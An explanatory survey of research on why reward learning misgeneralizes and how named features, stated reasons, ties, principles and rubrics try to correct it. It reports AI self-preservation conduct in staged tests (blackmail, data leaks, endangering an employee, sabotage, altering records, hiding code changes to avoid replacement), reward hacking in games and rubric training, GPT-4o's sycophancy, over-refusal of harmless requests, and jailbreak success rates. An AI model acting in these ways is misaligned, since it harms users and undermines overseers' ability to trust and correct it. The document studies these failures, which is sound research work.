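Length is an easy feature for a language model to exploit, because the model can always write more. In JudgmentBench, length also correlated with much of the lawyers' preference for the better memos. Developers can subtract points for length, but correcting for one known feature leaves the model free to exploit others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models that stayed closer to their starting point during training.

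Switching from comparisons to demonstrations does not always make a model more robust to spurious correlations. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found that preference-based training could be relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while imitating good answers held up better on complex, context-heavy tasks.

Sycophancy is a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

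The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong, but users sometimes favoured more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

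The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the many favourable ratings more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model. A named criterion with its own test might have carried more weight, and OpenAI has since said it would add a test for sycophancy.

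This is the company's early diagnosis, not a controlled experiment. It includes no rates of sycophancy before and after the update and does not separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. Thumbs-up ratings also judge one answer at a time, so the case shows more about the risks of using approval as a signal than about the risks of comparisons in particular.

### Asking which features mattered

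If the adviser says she chose a letter for its clear deadline, the learner no longer has to guess whether the deadline or the length mattered. One method in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such reasons by having people compare individual features as well as whole examples, for instance by saying which of two mushrooms has the better colour. The reward model trains on both kinds of comparison.

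Second, the learner treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It creates new pairs by swapping the values of those features and keeps the original choice as the label. When someone picks a large red box over a small blue one and mentions only size, the learner swaps the colours and adds the comparison that was missing from the data, a large blue box preferred to a small red one. If the person mentions one of six features, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs.

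In simulations, the combined method needed fewer examples to learn accurate rewards than comparisons alone did, and its advantage was largest when only one of six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, split them evenly between ordinary comparisons, feature comparisons and the full method, and asked each person 30 questions. The full method again gave the best reward models. People using it did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those making ordinary comparisons, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. People who compared every feature without describing the important ones did take longer.

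The method requires a known list of features and a reward that sums a separate contribution from each. A program must also be able to swap the features between two examples, which is simple for the colours of two boxes but much harder for the tone of two letters when everything else must stay the same.

### Using a reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, does not need a list of features. It attaches a short reason to a preference, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ. A neural network turns each trajectory into another list of the same length, φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

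φ∥ = [(φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is φ · θ, where θ represents the task description, so the reward also splits into a part the reason explains and a part it doesn't.

Suppose a large red cube scores 2 on the first part and 3 on the second, while a small blue cube scores 1 and 0. The total gap is four points, which already gives the person's choice a probability of 98 percent, so ordinary preference training has almost nothing left to correct. But three of the four points come from the part the reason does not explain, which might be colour. ReCouPLe changes the training in three ways:

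- The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the first part alone. Its one-point gap gives a probability of only 73 percent, so the model has to make more use of size.
- The consistency loss penalises the gap in the second part. In the strict version, the penalty is the square of the gap, here nine. A looser version only encourages the first gap to be larger than the second, and adds the ordinary preference loss.
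- A further penalty applies if the first part makes up too much of the total reward, so that the model still keeps other information about the task.

In the main test, the preferred trajectory always handled the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was red when the task was to pick or pull it and blue when the task was to push or place it. The researchers then swapped the colours. With camera images as input, the reward models ranked the right trajectory higher this often:

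| Training method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Choices only, four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Choices, with reasons as an extra training target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A score far below 50 percent means that the model mostly followed colour. Training on all four tasks together removed much of the error even without stated reasons, because red was paired with the larger cube in only two of them. Adding reasons removed most of the remaining error. Results were less consistent when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. On the pulling task, the strict version scored 86 percent after four-task training, slightly below the 91 percent for choices alone.

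Giving the model a reason matters, but so does how the model uses it. Removing the consistency loss lowered average accuracy after the colour swap from 87 to 73 percent in the numerical version of a two-task test. In the same setting, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the other methods, while the strict version reached 91 percent on picking.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. They trained on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall and lifting it over a wall, then tested on lifting and placing it with no wall. Accuracy on the new task was 55 percent with choices alone, 66 percent with the strict version and 63 percent with the looser one. Both versions were a real improvement over the near-chance result from choices alone, but their reward models were still unreliable, misordering more than a third of the pairs.

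### Where the reasons came from

A program supplied every reason in the ReCouPLe experiments. For the cubes, it always gave the true reason. For the tasks with walls, it picked a component of the true reward and was more likely to pick one that contributed more to the choice. Varying the wording of the reasons or leaving some out did little harm. The strict version scored 78 percent on picking after the colour swap when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, and 82 percent when all of them did.

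The people in the mushroom study wrote their own answers, but the researchers had just told them what made a mushroom tasty and trained them to calculate its score. The adviser, by contrast, would have to explain why she herself prefers a letter, and Simard and colleagues point out that teachers often cannot fully explain their preferences.

A wrong reason could do more damage than no reason. Suppose the adviser is drawn to a letter's warm tone but says she chose it because of the deadline. The strict version of ReCouPLe would penalise the reward model for using tone at all, and the swapping method would add a pair labelled as if she preferred the colder letter. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

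In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people teach a real robot through remarks such as "move farther from the stove" instead of choices. Their learner treats each remark as a sign that the person prefers a trajectory changed in that way to the original, and to trajectories changed in the ways other remarks would describe. People rated the results 23.9 percent higher on average than those of ordinary preference learning, and teaching was 11.3 percent more time-efficient. This is some evidence that people can give useful feedback in words, but not that they can correctly explain their past choices.

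### Reducing the problem without words

Better-chosen comparisons can also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still, so still water coincides with reaching the goal. Their method picks the most informative trajectory and asks a person to place it in a ranked list, allowing ties. It had the highest average reward on five of six tasks, mainly because fewer of its runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is modest because there were only five runs per task.

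Tie training adds pairs that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. For the boxes, a tie would be a red one and a blue one of the same size. The system labels one of them as the winner at random. If the model gives the two a score gap of m, its average loss is

½[log(1 + e^−m) + log(1 + e^m)]

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the gap m between the two options' scores is zero and 1.13 when m is two, so the only way to reduce it is to shrink the gap. On the hotel task, adding ties raised accuracy from 64 to 87 percent when the irrelevant features were reversed, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 92 percent.

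A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both options equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first train a model on ordinary comparisons and then choose the ties whose options it scores furthest apart. They tested this on another version of the hotel task and on a task in which safer answers usually contained more emojis. With 500 ties and the correlations reversed, accuracy on the hotel task was 92 percent with the chosen ties and 75 percent with randomly selected ones. On the emoji task, it was 68 and 59 percent.

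The judges in these experiments never had to give a reason, but the researchers used the kind of knowledge a reason would convey to construct the ties. They knew that emojis did not matter, so they could make a tie by deleting them from an answer. An accountancy firm could try to make ties by padding good letters with extra sentences. But if the adviser thinks padding makes a letter worse, the pairs are not ties, and labelling them at random would teach the system to ignore something she cares about.

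The firm could instead collect pairs of answers that experts judge to be equally good as each other. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about the method, agree that ties based on an imperfect check cannot improve a model beyond that check, though they can reduce its reliance on cruder cues. However, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training worsened translation and summarization, but did not when the training formula included a tie as a possible answer.

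## Whether named concepts and principles prevent misgeneralization

An expert who gives a reason for a preference shows a reward model which feature mattered in that one choice. She can also decide in advance which features a system may use, or write down the principles behind the behaviour she wants. Both methods seem promising for cases like CoinRun, where the rewards were correct but consistent with more than one goal.

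### Acting through named features

A concept bottleneck splits a model into two parts. The first turns the raw input x, such as a screen image, into a list of named concepts c. The second chooses the output y using only that list:

x → c → y

Anything missing from c cannot influence the output. An expert can therefore check which concepts a decision used and delete any that shouldn't matter.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, game-playing agents built this way. The agent first receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can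 read. In a skiing game, one branch steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away. With some expert guidance, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep-learning agents on all nine Atari games tested.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree of one SCoBot showed that it positioned its paddle based on its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99 percent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to track than the ball.

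Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. SCoBots and ordinary deep-learning agents both fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, had not revealed this weakness in the deep-learning agents. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

When the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents could play both versions of the game. They managed without seeing the opponent by returning steep shots that it had trouble catching.

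Naming the concepts did not prevent the error. With the full list, the concept-based agent made the same mistake as the others, because the list included "opponent's paddle", which predicted the right move almost perfectly in training. The names made the mistake visible and easy to fix, but a person still had to read the tree and know that the ball was what mattered. Deleting concepts also requires knowing the particular game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but a Ms. Pac-Man player needs it to tell dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

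The game Kangaroo has a different problem, reward hacking. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but an agent can earn more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the kangaroo's distance from the joey, and the guided agent then completed the level every time. Deep-learning agents and unguided SCoBots got fairly high scores without finishing it. Having "joey" and "distance" as named concepts made the extra reward easy to write, but the designer had to supply the goal of rescuing the joey.

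### What a bottleneck can let through

A concept bottleneck depends on the extractor that supplies its concepts. Delfosse and colleagues read nearly perfect object descriptions from the game's memory, but they also simulated a worse extractor that missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. With the worse extractor, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. This result is encouraging for Atari, but a concept like "promises nothing about an appeal" is much harder to extract from a letter than a paddle is from a screen. The list of concepts can also be incomplete, as it was for the SCoBots, which had no concept for the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze.

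Learned concept scores can carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the accountancy firm trains a system whose first part scores each draft's warmth from 0 to 1 and whose second part decides whether to send it. If the firm trains both parts together and longer letters earn more reward, the first part may learn to score warm, long letters at 0.81 and warm, short ones at 0.80. The second part can then act on the difference. A score with 100 possible values can carry up to 6.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no concept. The decision would appear to the adviser to be based on warmth, and deleting "length" from the list would not stop the system from using it.

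SCoBots avoid this route because the object descriptions and the functions that relate them stay fixed while the agent learns to act. Some other designs deliberately pass unnamed information to the part that chooses actions. Even fixed concepts can substitute for one another, so a system that can no longer use "length" may rely on "number of paragraphs" instead.

### Asking a language model to find the shortcut

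A language model can help identify how training might misgeneralize. In an early test, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner of a maze. Two-thirds of the way through training, they paused, showed GPT-4 records of 300 attempts, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training didn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

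The researchers followed GPT-4's suggestion and ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared pairs of these attempts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. They then used this model in place of the original reward when the mouse went back to the original mazes. They also varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse generalized better in seven of these settings and about as well as before in three. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same corner square. GPT-4 had named the right concept, but "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same behaviour in that setting, so even a good reward model has nothing to correct.

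### Deliberative alignment

For a language model, an expert can write principles instead of a list of permitted features. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with safety rules for o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI argued that models trained only on labelled answers have to reconstruct the standard behind the labels, which takes a lot of data and leaves them unsure about borderline cases. Earlier methods had often used written rules to produce the labels without showing the rules to the model. The new method had four steps:

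1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It put the relevant rules in the prompt, recorded the model's reasoning and answers, and deleted the rules from the records.
3. It trained the model on the records that passed a quality check, so that the model learned to recall and apply rules it could no longer see.
4. It continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that could read the rules.

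Steps two and three move the rules from the prompt into the weights. People wrote the rules but didn't have to write or label the answers.

o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests in disguise, and also less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI reported strong generalization to unfamiliar safety situations. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, including its long reasoning before each answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether the rules, the extra training or the reasoning made the difference.

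### Rules in the prompt and rules in training

Later experiments on small open models separate these explanations better. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a detailed set of safety rules with a short, general rule accompanied by example cases. They put each version in the prompt, and separately trained models on about 500 examples of reasoning from each. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies:

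| Method | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety reasoning | 44% | 84% |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78% | 56% |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72% | 48% |
| Training on plain refusals | 37% | 51% |
| Training on reasoning from detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Training on reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30% | 79% |

Putting rules in the prompt helped Deepthought, a model built to reason, but made Llama much easier to attack. Training on reasoning from the detailed rules barely protected Deepthought. Training on plain refusals protected it far better, but also taught both models to refuse many harmless requests.

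Jin and colleagues conclude that cases teach safety better than detailed rules. Their results lean that way, but the gap was only one point for Deepthought after training. The version with cases also had shorter rules, so either change could be responsible. Jin and colleagues suggest that long lists of rules encourage a model to match words. For example, a model with the rules in its prompt may refuse to discuss how to "eliminate jobs" at a company. The rules have then made the model more sensitive to a spurious feature, the word "eliminate".

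Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, let models look up rules when they judged it necessary. The collection had 107 rules in 21 categories. For Qwen3-4B, average results over several tests were:

| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 66% | 6% |
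| One-sentence reminder in the prompt | 78% | 13% |
| Looking up rules, no training | 93% | 23% |
| Training on reasoning that cites rules | 90% | 22% |
| Looking up rules, after imitation training | 96% | 16% |
| Looking up rules, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 99% | 6% |

An untrained model that could look up the rules did about as well as one trained to reason from rules, so most of the gain in safety didn't require training. Neither model reliably identified cases where a rule didn't apply. Adding harmless requests to the rule-citing training data lowered refusals of such requests to 18 percent, but also lowered safety to 83 percent.

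Much of the improvement in the last row probably came from data on where the rules stop applying, rather than from the rules themselves. The reinforcement learning stage explicitly rewarded answers to harmless requests, and one of the five tests came from the same benchmark as the harmless-looking training requests. Refusals on that test fell from 79 percent with untrained lookup to 6 percent. On the other four tests, the average fell only from 9.5 to 6.0 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the original model. The same safety classifier, Qwen3-Guard, also supplied the training rewards and the test verdicts.

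Reasoning at run time doesn't protect a model by itself, either. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that training on ordinary mathematics or code can lead a reasoning model to bypass its safety training in its reasoning, for instance by assuming that the user has a harmless purpose. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model that wrote its own safety guideline and then trained on it handled both harmful and harmless requests better, but attackers who adapted their methods still succeeded.

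### Explaining the principle before giving examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a principle can settle what examples leave open. They wanted models to learn a value from chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences were consistent with a taste for either affordable things or American things.

Before this training, one Llama 3.1-8B model read generated documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another read documents that explained them by American values. The first came to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Both had trained on identical chats, so the documents must account for the difference. The chats mattered too, because models that read the documents without them generalized less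 well. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value.

A second experiment used a test in which the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were single exchanges with no tools. Training first on documents about the intended principles and then on these conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. With training on conversations that included written reasoning, as in the third step of deliberative alignment, the rates were 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

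The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so Li and colleagues checked whether more conversations would work as well. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations, and needed roughly a tenth to a sixtieth as much conversation data to match the others. But with written reasoning and enough conversations, Qwen3 got close to zero harmful actions without the documents, so extra examples could replace the explanation for that model, at least on this test. Written reasoning in the examples was not essential, because models trained on the documents and then on conversations without it still did better than models trained only on conversations with it.

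The researchers wrote the principles specifically to address fear of termination and the belief that ends justify means, and the test provokes both. The models had to apply the principles in a new format, but to a problem the researchers had foreseen.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed rules instead. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. The two differed more in how often models misused a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbids. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with only the rules, 12 percent with the extra rules and 2 percent with the explanations. The amount of training data was equal, so these differences came from the content of the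 specifications.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on staged temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|
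| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with the ethical reasons explained | About 3% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the principles | 19% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation barely helped. Selecting examples with the company's own preference model, trained for RLHF, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that model was a poor judge of these situations.

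More data does not explain the improvement in the third row, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 examples. The advice dataset, in which the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, was also small, at 3 million tokens. Its effect depended on the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. That rewrite may have improved the answers in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to stated reasons alone.

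Run-time reasoning may also have contributed. Before the advice training, models that chose blackmail often reasoned that their assigned goal justified it. In one test after the training, the model listed five options and rejected blackmail as a violation of its values, even though the training examples contained no private reasoning, only explanations addressed to the user.

Training directly on the temptations also produced a good test score that partly hid other misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In later simulations of other workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change, so good results on the blackmail test don't rule out other failures.

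### When principles did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. They are unsure what made the stories work, and suspect that any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

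On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the two models trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the model trained on examples of AIs behaving badly did better than the one trained on examples of AIs behaving well. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in them behave well.

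This is consistent with the cheese experiment. OpenAI's documents were mostly fictional scenarios that did not explain a specification for the model itself, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them. In Li and colleagues' tests, documents alone also worked far less well than documents plus examples. No one yet knows which of these differences matters most.

In 2026, Google DeepMind tried teaching Gemini 3 Flash a short list of desirable traits, using chat examples of the traits and documents about them. The chat examples improved behaviour on all four tests of unfamiliar situations, and the documents helped on most. The team also tried preference pairs, in which one answer showed the trait and the other didn't. These sometimes gave slightly better results than examples alone, but not consistently, and the training was harder to keep stable.

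To teach "appropriate agency", the team built an early dataset of examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. The model learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Shah and colleagues' Gopher had made almost the same mistake with "6 + 2". "Appropriate agency" was a named trait and each example was reasonable, but the data had too few cases where the model should simply answer.

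The DeepMind models could also list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. So if an accountancy firm has a rule against promising that an appeal will succeed, asking its system to recite the rule would reveal little about whether the system follows it. A better test is to send the system a series of messages from an anxious client who keeps asking for that promise.

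## How expert decompositions fail

To decompose a task, an expert has to put her knowledge into words. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to state it. Studies of surgeons, who have to explain procedures to trainees, give some idea of how much experts leave out.

### What surgeons leave out

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision. A researcher then watched the recordings and interviewed each surgeon about their thinking, using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work.

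The interviews produced a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough to examine and how hard it is safe to push. While teaching, the surgeons had covered this much of the list:

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, saying what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps, explaining how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

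All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice, which makes a skill automatic, so that people stop paying conscious attention to its parts and can no longer recall them all. But the list came from the same three surgeons and a single interviewer, so there was no outside standard to check it against.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a stronger test, in which researchers also interviewed three surgeons who had not done the teaching. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the throat that lets a patient breathe. The teaching surgeons left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. The full list of steps had only five decisions, so 73 percent is about 11 omissions out of 15. In interviews, the surgeons covered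 44 percent of the list from memory and 66 percent after the interviewer's questions, so a structured interview with one expert still missed a third of it.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) had trauma surgeons describe an emergency repair to the main artery of the thigh. Those working from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the decisions. Surgeons with instruments and visual aids in front of them described the steps more completely. A structured interview with one randomly chosen surgeon produced a more complete description than the unaided ones, although a single interview isn't enough to tell how much the results would vary.

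Asking several experts should also help. If three experts each independently omitted 70 percent of the decisions, about 34 percent of the decisions would be missing from all three decompositions. The real overlap is probably larger, because experts are likely to have automated the same parts of a task.

Missing decisions are a particular problem after a distribution shift, because they determine what to do when a case is unusual. The accountancy adviser might list "work out the penalty" but forget to mention that she always considers whether illness explains the delay. Her procedure would work for routine letters but fail for a client who has been in hospital.

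Sullivan and colleagues estimate that recovering this knowledge takes 30 to 35 hours of work by trained analysts for each hour of expertise. The recovered knowledge seems to help human learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 81st percentile of the comparison group. But Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies changed the design of the teaching as well as the source of its content, so the recovered knowledge may not account for the whole effect.

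### Grader errors and rubric gaps

Rubrics are also open to reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes:

- In a grader error, the grader misapplies a criterion. For example, a criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the grader gives credit for the recommendation alone.
- In a rubric gap, the grader applies every criterion correctly, but no criterion covers the fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

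Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training regraded the answers.

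Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

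The increases are better evidence of exploitation than the levels. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a grader that makes mistakes will give some undeserved new credits even if the model has learned nothing. But counting only unanimous rejections keeps the figures low. The panel can also be wrong, and its members agreed with human experts only about as well as the strong grader did.

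On HealthBench, a separate check, the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that. The weak grader's own scores did not show this decline, because they kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, the grader treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it, and in 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

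Another experiment shows more directly that a grader's bias can cause this kind of failure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for praising its own answer lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. Within each of the two datasets, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Spurious features gain weight in preference learning in the same way.

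A developer who can't afford a panel of frontier models could still detect when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric. In all four runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest score from the panel. But this measure can't detect a rubric gap, because it tracks progress towards answers written to satisfy the same rubric.

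### Faults that no criterion covers

Even with the strong grader, the medical model got worse in ways its rubrics didn't measure. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original on 86 percent of prompts. The same three frontier models, judging without the rubrics, preferred the original on 78 percent. They gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
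|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent to avoiding faults. It is much easier to list facts that a good answer should mention than to list every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones.

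This explanation rests on correlations. The decline may also be exaggerated because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No people took part in this comparison.

The rubrics were also machine-written, so the result is only indirect evidence about experts' rubrics. HealthBench's physician-written criteria put about 22 percent of their weight on avoiding faults, more than the machine-written rubrics do. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with this better balance. But the judges who gave these ratings never saw the physicians' criteria, and the model had trained on the machine-written ones, so the smaller decline probably has more to do with the prompts than with the physicians' criteria.

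### Three repairs

Between August and October 2026, researchers proposed changing which criteria count at each step, how they combine and what they check.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. They reasoned that a model can easily settle on a shortcut that earns the same credit at every step. Shan and Shao similarly describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single version of the criteria.

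Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. A second version therefore drops similar criteria together.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave Qwen3-8B these scores on separate benchmarks:

| | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
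|---|---|---|
| Medicine, highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, highest score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

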